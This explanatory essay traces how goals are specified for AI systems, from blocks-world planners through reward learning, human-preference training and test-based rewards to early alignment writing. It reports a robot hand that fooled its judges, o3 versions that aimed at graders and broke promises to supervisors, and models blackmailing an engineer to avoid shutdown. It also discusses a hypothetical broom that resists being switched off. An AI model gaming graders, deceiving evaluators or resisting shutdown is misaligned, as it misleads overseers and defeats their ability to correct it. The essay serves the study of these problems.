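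The sufficiency assumption, that whatever the goal leaves out doesn't matter, survived almost unchanged. If anything, the new programs relied on it more. When Blockhead has to dig out a block, it moves everything above it to the table, and Chapman explains that you don't care what the junk is. That is why the circuit can be so small. A classical planner had a list of facts that included every block's position, so a user could add a condition about any block. Blockhead keeps no such list. A dont-disturb constraint, which forbids an agent to change certain things on the way to its goal, could not refer to things that never had a marker on them. A designer could build in a further check for them, but only by thinking of it beforehand.

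Neither program showed how a user might give it a new goal. Agre and Chapman say that Pengi pursues "particular concrete goals", such as killing certain bees, keeping away from others and winning the game. They had designed the circuit around these goals, and the makers of Pengo had decided what counted as winning. Chapman accepted that Pengi was specific to its domain, but he regarded this as a limitation of the program, not of the research. Weld and Etzioni later objected more generally that people have to re-engineer a reactive agent for each goal. Chapman denied that Pengi was reactive, but it would still need re-engineering. With STRIPS, by contrast, a user could replace the goal formula and leave the rest of the program alone.

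Blockhead is a partial exception. A user can ask it for any tower by building an example on the right-hand side of the table, so nobody has to describe the goal in words or symbols. But the user must already have built what they want, and Blockhead can only copy the example. Even spelling "fruitcake" without a model to copy would have required what Chapman calls a small modification to the system.

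Agre and Chapman suggested how a more capable agent might take on new purposes. If Pengo became harder, they wrote, Pengi might sometimes have to refer to a plan in ordinary language, perhaps with advice on which bees to attack and when. Pengi would have to interpret this advice as a person interprets directions to the subway. In 1988 they had tapes of people doing this but had only begun to model it on a computer.

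## Did learning the reward remove the need to state a goal?

Chapman's Blockhead let a user ask for a tower by building one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores, later took this idea much further. From about 2000 they tried to infer what people want from their actions, from rewards people had written imperfectly, and from people's choices between two video clips. The input people had to supply looked less and less like a formula, until developers of language models brought back something very close to the old goal condition.

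### From a pass mark to a score

In reinforcement learning, the goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions with numbers. The agent tries to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first action and γ is a "discount factor" between 0 and 1, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A goal condition G is the special case that pays 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere:

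R(s) = 1 if s ⊇ G, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the task ends when the agent reaches a goal state. In the three-block problem with the goal on(A,B), moving C to the table and then A onto B earns rewards of 0 and then 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.9. The three-move plan that puts C at the bottom of the tower earns 0.81. The agent therefore prefers the shorter plan, as many classical planners do, and C's position still adds no reward.

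Other reward values allow finer distinctions. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a small grid with a flag worth +1 and a fire worth −1. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, point out that "reach the flag as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Both agents fail, but most people would prefer the one that stays at the start, and the −1 encodes that preference.

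Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number. This "reward hypothesis" is the expressibility assumption with numbers in place of predicates. Planners had mostly left that assumption unstated, but Sutton stated it openly, so other researchers could look for counterexamples.

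### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice must use Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the present state and action. They cannot express some simple tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Bob may choose any direction, but whether a step east is right depends on his earlier steps, which the state does not record.

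Another of their examples has a short proof. In a slightly dressed-up version, Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each he can ring a bell or blow a whistle. He must use the bell in one room and the whistle in the other, either way round. Write b₁ and w₁ for the rewards in the first room and b₂ and w₂ for those in the second. The two acceptable routines earn b₁ + w₂ and w₁ + b₂ per round trip, and the two unacceptable ones earn b₁ + b₂ and w₁ + w₂. Each pair adds up to b₁ + b₂ + w₁ + w₂. If both acceptable routines earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first pair would have to add up to more than the second, so no choice of rewards works. (Discounting changes the weight of the second room but not the argument.)

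A designer can efficiently check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct it if it does. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed by a reward. Random tasks are not much like the ones people care about, so the proportion that were inexpressible means little in practice. A more worrying result for a designer is that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in.

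Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy five axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth requires the value u of a course of events to break up step by step:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step and h is everything after it. The first step may add to the value of what follows or shrink it, but it may not reverse the order of preference. The bell-and-whistle task breaks this axiom because blowing the whistle in the second room is the better choice only if the bell was rung in the first.

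Goals with a limit attached can break one of the older axioms, independence, which requires the order of two options to stay the same when the same alternative is mixed into both. Suppose somebody may spend £10 a day on average. Outing A costs £10, while outing B costs £15 and is more fun. A is the better choice because B exceeds the budget. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the outing and a day at home, which costs nothing. Either outing then costs less than £10 on average, so B is the better choice.

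Researchers have found ways around several of these limits. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others handled counterexamples like the two-room one in 2022 by using a richer state. If the state includes Bob's last move, a reward for repeating it is easy to write. Another approach uses several rewards at once, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of rewards can always pick out a given set of acceptable deterministic policies. What a reward can express therefore depends on the vocabulary, as it did with on(A,B), and somebody has to notice what the vocabulary lacks.

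In all of these results, Alice already knows precisely which behaviours she would accept. Abel and colleagues deliberately separate what a task is from how to convey it to Bob, and they study the second. But someone who wants a robot to clean the kitchen has no list of acceptable policies, and may not know whether they would accept one until they see it.

### Reading the goal from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms that take behaviour assumed to be optimal and look for a reward that would explain it. This reverses the usual problem of computing good behaviour from a reward. With this approach, a person could show a machine what they want without writing it down.

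Learning a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose somebody moves C to the table and then puts A onto B. They may want A on B, or they may want C on the table and have put A onto B to save space, or they may want both. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell call this "degeneracy" and deal with it by choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the researchers chose the criterion, and the person stacking the blocks may not have had such a clear-cut preference.

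More demonstrations help only if they show the person choosing between the remaining possibilities. If the person never has to choose between keeping the block unscratched and using a shorter plan, the demonstrations won't show how much a scratch matters.

Driving is a natural use for the method because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one thing off against another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that learns such a task from an expert. The algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A designer no longer has to state the trade-offs by choosing the weights, but still has to list the features, so the method keeps the expressibility assumption. If the list includes speed and distance from other cars but nothing related to the passenger's nausea, the algorithm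 can learn to imitate a gentle driver only as far as gentleness affects speed and distance.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identified two more problems. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. Making the person's reward the robot's objective easily fixes this. Second, a person who acts as if the robot weren't there may be a poor teacher. Making coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

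Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number or set of numbers, θ, that only the human knows. In one example, the two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot also assumes the human simply makes whatever is worth most.

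| Human makes | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 0.75, the middle of the range above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.80 = 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 0.5, the only value that makes this choice optimal | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The human gives up 0.04 on their own move to gain 3.2 on the robot's. In general, the best demonstration therefore differs from what would be best if the human were alone, which is the behaviour inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes.

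In this game nobody has to state the goal, and the robot can ask questions or wait for guidance. But the human knows θ from the first move, and θ never changes, so the game still assumes separability, with the goal fixed in advance but hidden from the robot. This fits somebody who knows which office supplies they want better than it fits Simon's architect, whose client discovers some requirements only as the design takes shape.

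Researchers still work on such "assistance games" but have found them hard to solve at a realistic size. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the few earlier attempts as small grids with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons, and about ten possible reward settings or fewer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. The original game also has only one human. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extended it to more than one in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) and ran into known impossibility theorems about voting, which suggest that people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

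### A written reward as evidence

People often do write a reward, and it usually contains some information about what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating that reward as evidence of the designer's wishes rather than as their definition. The paper's example again features Alice, who is now designing a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never considered.

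A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as whatever the formula happens to make of it, and may drive straight in. The alternative is to ask which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that the robot earns on the training maps when it follows the written reward. β represents how good a designer Alice is. The formula, combined with a starting estimate of which true rewards are plausible, gives each candidate a probability. The training maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, and both remain possible. The robot considers a sample of the candidates and chooses a route that does well even if the worst of them is true, so it goes round the lava.

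In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots of this kind crossed the lava less often than literal ones did, even when they had no sensor reading that stood for "lava". Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. For the others, the sorting made it harder to work out which rewards fitted the training behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

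This method departs further from the sufficiency assumption than the others, because the robot treats whatever the reward leaves out as unknown instead of unimportant. But the robot does this only for things that were missing in training. If the gripper had scratched blocks throughout Alice's tests, when a gentler one was available, and her reward had still not penalised scratches, the robot would conclude that she probably didn't mind them, although she may not have looked for them.

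Caution would also make the same robot steer round an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential. They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward, so the robot's representation must still be able to capture roughly what the designer wants. For example, a robot that represented terrain only by its colour values would probably have no candidate that fitted Alice's wishes, because its rewards are weighted sums of those values.

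### Nine hundred comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate as well as hard to describe. No person can show a one-legged simulated robot how to move its joints in a backflip, but almost anybody can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on this difference. Their system runs three processes at once:

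1. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell.
3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

The comparisons become a reward through a formula that resembles the rating system in chess. Write R₁ for the total reward that the network predicts over the first clip and R₂ for the total over the second. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

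P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have the same total reward, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, assuming the person answers at random 10% of the time. As with inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward fits the choices. For instance, adding the same amount to the reward at every moment of two equally long clips doesn't change the probabilities.

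A person spent less than an hour making the 900 comparisons that taught the agent to backflip, land upright and do it again. In that time, the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours.

Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to engineer a reward for such behaviours by hand. That is easy to overstate, because OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the same work, prints one. It took two hours to write:

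reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The first factor is how fast the robot is rotating backwards. The others increase the reward when it is high up, when its joints are pushing in the direction they are already moving, and when it is travelling backwards. No factor covers landing. The formula worked, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on comparisons. Elegance was hard to include because the formula has to use the robot's sensor readings, and none of them measures whether a flip looks right.

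Two flips in one jump are harder still, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn this, while one whose reward could depend on the past learned it from 300 comparisons. The theoretical limits that Abel and colleagues described had a practical effect here.

### Who judges, and what do they see?

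The comparisons replaced a formula, but the people making them still needed instructions. For the standard test tasks, contractors did most of the judging, and Christiano and colleagues reprint the guide they received. Contractors were told to select the clip "in which better things happen", with an explanation of what counted as better in each task. For the one-legged robot, the first priority is that its centre moves to the right, and if the two clips are about equal, the one with the higher centre wins. For one racing game, they should prefer clips in which the car stays level with the others, though having no cars around is fine too. These instructions state goals in English and give an order of priority, but they are written for people, who can interpret a phrase like "approximately up".

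What the judges can see also limits what the agent can learn. The original rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for using a lot of force at the joints, which the researchers removed because force is invisible in a video. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games, and told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. If a robot had reached a good position by knocking something over before the clip began, the judge was not supposed to count that. This is in effect the sufficiency assumption again, applied to the clip instead of the formula.

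In another experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the human judges approved. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges gauge depth, which solved the problem for this task but depended on someone noticing it.

The choice of judges mattered too. The researchers judged the backflip themselves, so the people who wanted the flip also decided whether it was good. Contractors had to rely on the guide, and the researchers suspect that disagreements between contractors were one reason human feedback sometimes did worse than simulated feedback.

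The method loosens separability because judges keep comparing clips while the agent learns, so they can respond to behaviour that nobody foresaw. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons also weaken expressibility, since a judge has to recognise what is wanted but doesn't have to describe it. Checkability becomes a matter of opinion, which is presumably what one wants for a backflip but is less satisfactory for a computer program that has to run.

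### The return of pass or fail

Language models later went through the same kind of training, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. For programming and mathematics, developers then added verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic pass-or-fail check, such as a unit test or a proof checker. A typical one looks familiar:

reward = 1 if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

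Rewarding a program for passing tests brings back the planner's goal condition. Tests are cheap to run, aren't affected by fatigue, and can't be fooled by a robot hand positioned to look as if it is grasping an object. Passing them is also once again sufficient for success, because anything they don't cover earns no reward. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts lists and the tests contain three lists, a program that stores the three sorted answers and returns them passes.

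Some models do aim at the check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 language model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. One version added unrelated text processing to its code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but other data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking. But in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. Because of that design, the figures don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

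The larger difficulty is that a model that pursues the developer's aim behaves exactly like one that pursues the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The model's goal therefore can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Ng and Russell would have recognised this problem, because inverse reinforcement learning had the same difficulty inferring a person's goal.

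To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two. Then each copy faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. (The researchers did not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.) These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

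| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version behaved very honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who saw only that condition would have had no reason to worry. On 14 sets of programming tasks, where the beliefs concerned style, such as the choice of quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the size of the trend varied between tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved.

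The team also examined OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This suggests that learning to exploit one check makes a model more sensitive to graders in general. The evidence on training over time is more limited because it comes from a single run of one model, and developers normally add safety training before release. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a good pass rate shows what a model is trying to do.

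### Reasons instead of test cases

A developer who finds that a model misbehaves in a test can train it on similar cases until it passes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their tests placed a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

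Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the answers also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. But training on cases like the test mainly made the test less useful for detecting problems, and did not improve the results of separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour.

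Another set of training data worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully. The assistant has no dilemma of its own and no tools to misuse. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this data achieved as much on the original tests as 85 million tokens of cases resembling those tests, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. In a different experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

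These are one company's experiments on its own older models, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high. The kinds of data also differ in more than one way, so the benefit may come partly from better-written answers and not only from including reasons. Still, the comparison shows that a model can pass a test without behaving much better elsewhere, and that training on something quite unlike the test can improve behavior both on the test and elsewhere.

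In this method, people still state what they want, but they do so in prose and give reasons. Goals have to be expressible only in a much looser sense than in planning, because a principle written in English can mention things for which nobody has defined a predicate. The drawback is that compliance can't be checked mechanically. To prepare the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The model trained on the data misbehaved 19% of the time without the rewriting and about 1% of the time with it. One topic was a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, where two careful readers could easily disagree about what the same principle requires, and Claude decided which reading to follow.

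## Did early writing on AI alignment take its idea of a goal from planning?

People worried about badly stated goals long before language models could be trained on principles written in English. The best-known examples in early writing on AI alignment resemble planning problems. A machine has a one-sentence goal, such as making paperclips or filling a cauldron, and pursues it to harmful extremes. Alignment writers may have taken this idea of a goal from classical planning, but they could also have taken it from economics or engineering, where people had been stating objectives in a single line for decades. The early writers' citations help to distinguish these sources, as do the features of a planner's goal that their arguments need.

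### Supergoals and subgoals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a design for AI that would benefit people. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. Much of its vocabulary is familiar from planning. A supergoal is something the system values for its own sake, and a subgoal is valuable only for what it leads to. For example, opening the car door is a step towards getting into the car, which is a step towards getting to work. A goal describes a state of the world or a set of states, which is close to a goal condition in planning. Yudkowsky notes that an enormous number of physical states fit the description "the house has a temperature of 73".

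That example is a thermostat, however, which belongs to control engineering. The arithmetic also differs from a planner's. In one worked case, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. In STRIPS, a subgoal was a precondition to make true, with no probability or value attached. Yudkowsky adds that a mind with enough computing power could do without subgoals and judge each action by how far it expected the action to fulfil the supergoals, which is much closer to decision theory than to STRIPS.

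Yudkowsky also anticipated the comparison and rejected it. In a note beside a diagram, he tells readers not to worry about "the classical-AI look", because a box named "Goal B" need not be a data structure. In another, he denies that the box "Fulfill user requests" is a "suggestively named LISP token" (LISP was the main programming language of early AI). The phrase expresses McDermott's old complaint about programs with parts called GOAL, though Yudkowsky doesn't name him. Six of the 20 references are fiction. Only one is a technical paper on AI by another researcher, about a program that learned its own rules of thumb, and none is about planning.

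A missing citation is weak evidence, since hardly anyone cites a source for a word like "subgoal". A writer who disclaims a resemblance to classical AI has obviously noticed it and expects readers to notice it too. At least one reader took the diagrams more literally. In *Novamente goal system*, Ben Goertzel, who was designing an AI system called Novamente, described Yudkowsky's proposal as a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top. He compared it to a part of his own system called the "MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode", the kind of name that McDermott wanted to replace with G0034.

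### A goal that might be mistaken

The 2001 proposal departs furthest from planning in how the system should regard its own goals. Suppose an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to remove G3. If the AI lets them, it will later pursue only two of its three present goals, so it stops them in order to keep pursuing all three. A STRIPS planner could never reach this conclusion, because none of its operators can change its goal.

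Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the AI treat its supergoals as hypotheses about what the programmers were trying to describe, not as "correct by definition". The programmers' comments then become evidence. In the example, the AI starts out 90% sure that some action X is friendly. Out of 100,000 imagined worlds, X is friendly in 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly call it unfriendly in only 9 of those. X is unfriendly in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000. If they do object, the probability that X is unfriendly rises from 10% to

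9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9%

The AI now has a reason to accept the programmers' correction, because it expects them to know something it doesn't. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, used a similar idea 16 years later. Yudkowsky warned that the approach would fail if the AI cared about the typed comments themselves, because they would become its real goal and it could type them itself.

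The proposal therefore drops the assumption of sufficiency, since the stated goal may leave out something important. It also relaxes the assumption of separability, because the goal can change while the AI acts. Few earlier planning papers had departed this far from the two assumptions.

### Numbers from economics

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would come to approximate rational economic behaviour, and would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named his source. It was expected-utility theory, which he traced to the mathematician John von Neumann. The theory gives each outcome a numerical utility U and ranks actions by their average utility, weighted by probability:

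EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The argument for using it is that agents who depart from it waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without making any overall progress.

Omohundro argued that AI systems would all face the same pressures, whether they contained neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A system's builders might leave its goals implicit in an algorithm, but a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to work out those goals and write them down, so that later versions will still pursue them. The system therefore ends up writing the goal formula that a person would supply at the start in STRIPS.

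Omohundro was less concerned about what the formula should contain. If a chess robot's utility is the number in its internal win counter, the robot may increase the number without playing. He proposed defining the utility by what you "actually want to happen in the world". This solves the problem only if someone can write that down, so it relies on the expressibility assumption.

Yudkowsky used a similar argument in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances halved by a coin toss. Such a person would pay a penny before the toss to switch to the riskier option and, if they won the toss, another penny to switch back, losing two cents for no gain. Yudkowsky said this kind of result justifies talking about advanced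 agents in terms of utility functions.

But the result shows only that a sufficiently consistent agent acts *as if* it had a utility function. It doesn't show that the machine contains such a function or that anyone installed one. Omohundro needed his separate argument about self-rewriting systems to conclude that the machine would contain one.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook with the planning chapter, describes a "standard model" in which people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run. He finds the same model in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost function, in statistics, where a procedure minimises a loss function, and in operations research and economics. Classical planning fits the model too, but if so many fields share it, its presence in alignment writing is weak evidence of where the writers got it.

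### As many paperclips as possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's proposal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team made a mistake when designing this goal, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

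A classical planner couldn't accept "make as many paperclips as possible" as a goal, because one more paperclip would always be better and so no final state could satisfy it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also considers a goal that a planner could accept, which is to make 32 paperclips. A planner would stop at 32. Adding probabilities and maximisation makes this harmless-looking goal a problem, because an agent that maximises expected utility might keep recounting the paperclips in case it had made a mistake, gathering more resources for the tests, as long as it had nothing better to do.

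Bostrom's 2012 references also suggest that his idea of a goal did not come from planning. They include philosophers of motivation and reasons, Yudkowsky, and Omohundro's "pioneering papers", but no research papers on planning. Bostrom defines intelligence partly as skill at planning and "means-ends reasoning", which sounds like the General Problem Solver, but philosophers had discussed means and ends since Aristotle, and he takes the separation of beliefs from motives from David Hume. He also lists the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which covers both classical planning and utility theory, so the citation doesn't show whether he drew on planning.

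Bostrom comes closer to planning's idea of a goal in a 2003 passage. He argues that a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clear top goal would have no reason to abandon that goal, and that this is a good reason to build one that way. In AI, "declarative" describes knowledge written as statements instead of built into procedures. Bostrom is recommending something very like a planner's goal, but as a design choice rather than a fact about minds, and he doubts that people have a top goal at all.

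However, he didn't think the goal would be easy to choose, and suggested asking the superintelligence to help work out the "real intention of our request". By 2012 he was confident about simpler goals, and wrote that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. Others at MIRI later doubted even this. In a 2017 talk at Google, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said that even with an unlimited computer he couldn't build a smarter-than-human system that would maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. "Diamond" is a much clearer idea than "human welfare", so Soares was giving up the assumption of expressibility for nearly every goal that concerns the world outside a computer.

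A planner's goal is defined exactly, while Bostrom's final goals are looser. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, reports finding no definition of "final goal" there and interprets him as assuming that someone could program a superintelligence with stable, overriding ones. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument about resources and self-preservation also needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Such an account is easy to give for a planning goal like on(A,B), because clearing A leaves one fewer move to make. It is much less clear what would promote a goal like philanthropy.

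### Filling the cauldron

The cauldron is the best test, because here the stated goal really is a planner's. Yudkowsky used it in 2016, and Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, credits his version to a talk by Yudkowsky. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares supposes that Mickey wrote the broom a program with this utility function:

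U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty

This is a goal condition with a score attached, like the reward for on(A,B). Given the condition, a classical planner finds a sequence of bucket pours that makes full(cauldron) true. Because the effects of each action are certain, the planner has nothing left to do once full(cauldron) is in the state.

Soares gives the broom a different program, which looks for the action with the highest *expected* score. He identifies two faults. The function leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if somebody dies. And the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always raise its score a little. Perhaps there is a leak, or "full" means slightly above the brim. With some invented probabilities, and counting only the flood among Mickey's other concerns, the two faults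 combine like this:

| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full | Broom's expected score | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when it looks full | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring and flood the workshop | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.9999 − 10 = −9.0001 |

The broom's choice makes a flood certain in exchange for an extra 0.0009. Soares quotes Russell's general explanation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Planners have a milder version of this problem. In the STRIPS example, object C ended up at b because the robot happened to need to go there, whereas the broom ruins the floor because doing so slightly helps it achieve its objective.

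A penalty for effort would make the broom stop. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, each further bucket halves its remaining doubt, and the penalty is 0.0001 per bucket. The next three buckets raise its confidence by 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125, each more than the penalty, but a fourth would add only 0.0000625, so the broom stops after three. But Mickey has to choose the size of the penalty, and three buckets may already be enough to wet the floor.

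Turning the broom off is harder. If it expects a lower score when suspended, it has a reason to prevent this, and in the film it multiplies. Adding a point for being suspended once someone presses a button gives the broom a reason to press the button itself or to guard it, depending on whether it can score more easily by being suspended or by continuing its task. MIRI's researchers tried adding a correction so that the broom expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. The broom then leaves the button alone, but it acts as though nobody will ever press it. It would therefore approve an update that deletes the button from its code, or build a helper that ignores the button.

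### What depends on the formula?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares all used simple goals to show that simple goals go wrong, so they plainly rejected the sufficiency assumption. They might still have kept the planners' picture of a goal as a formula that somebody installs and the machine then pursues. Their conclusions depend on it to different degrees:

| Conclusion | What it requires | Does it need an installed formula? |
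|---|---|---|
| The broom ignores the flood | Whatever guides it leaves floods out | No. A learned reward or a set of tests can leave them out too |
| The broom never stops | It maximises an expected score, and effort costs nothing | No. But it does need maximisation, and a planner with the same formula stops |
| The broom resists being switched off | It foresees the result and doesn't take Mickey's wish as a reason to stop | No. But its aim has to stay fixed |
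| The broom knows what Mickey meant and floods the room anyway | Its aims are separate from its knowledge | No. But the separation has to exist, as it does by design in a planner |

The flood requires the least theory of any part of the cauldron example. Weld and Etzioni's pothole robot had already left an oil slick in an example without probabilities, and the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had a reward that no one wrote by hand. The endless pouring can't have come from classical planning, because a classical planner has no uncertainty to reduce. The whole example can be constructed from decision theory alone, but not from STRIPS alone. This seems stronger evidence than the missing citations that decision theory was the main source.

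The last conclusion most resembles planning. If we added to the three-block problem the fact that its owner prefers C on the table, the planner would store that fact and produce the same plan, because a PDDL file keeps the goal separate from the facts. Soares likewise separates a system's objective from its model of the world. He says a system may learn a great deal about human language and concepts without any of it "leaking out" to change the objective.

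In his talk, Soares also gives an argument that doesn't depend on anyone installing a formula. Natural selection "trained" humans only to spread their genes, but they ended up wanting love, good food and justice instead, and they use contraception. Similarly, developers might train a network for one objective and get a system that pursues another, which matched the first only during training. Nobody writes the resulting goal or can read it off the program. Soares still assumes that the system will have some definite goal, but this is now a prediction about what training produces, and experiments could in principle disprove it.

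### The dispute of 2023

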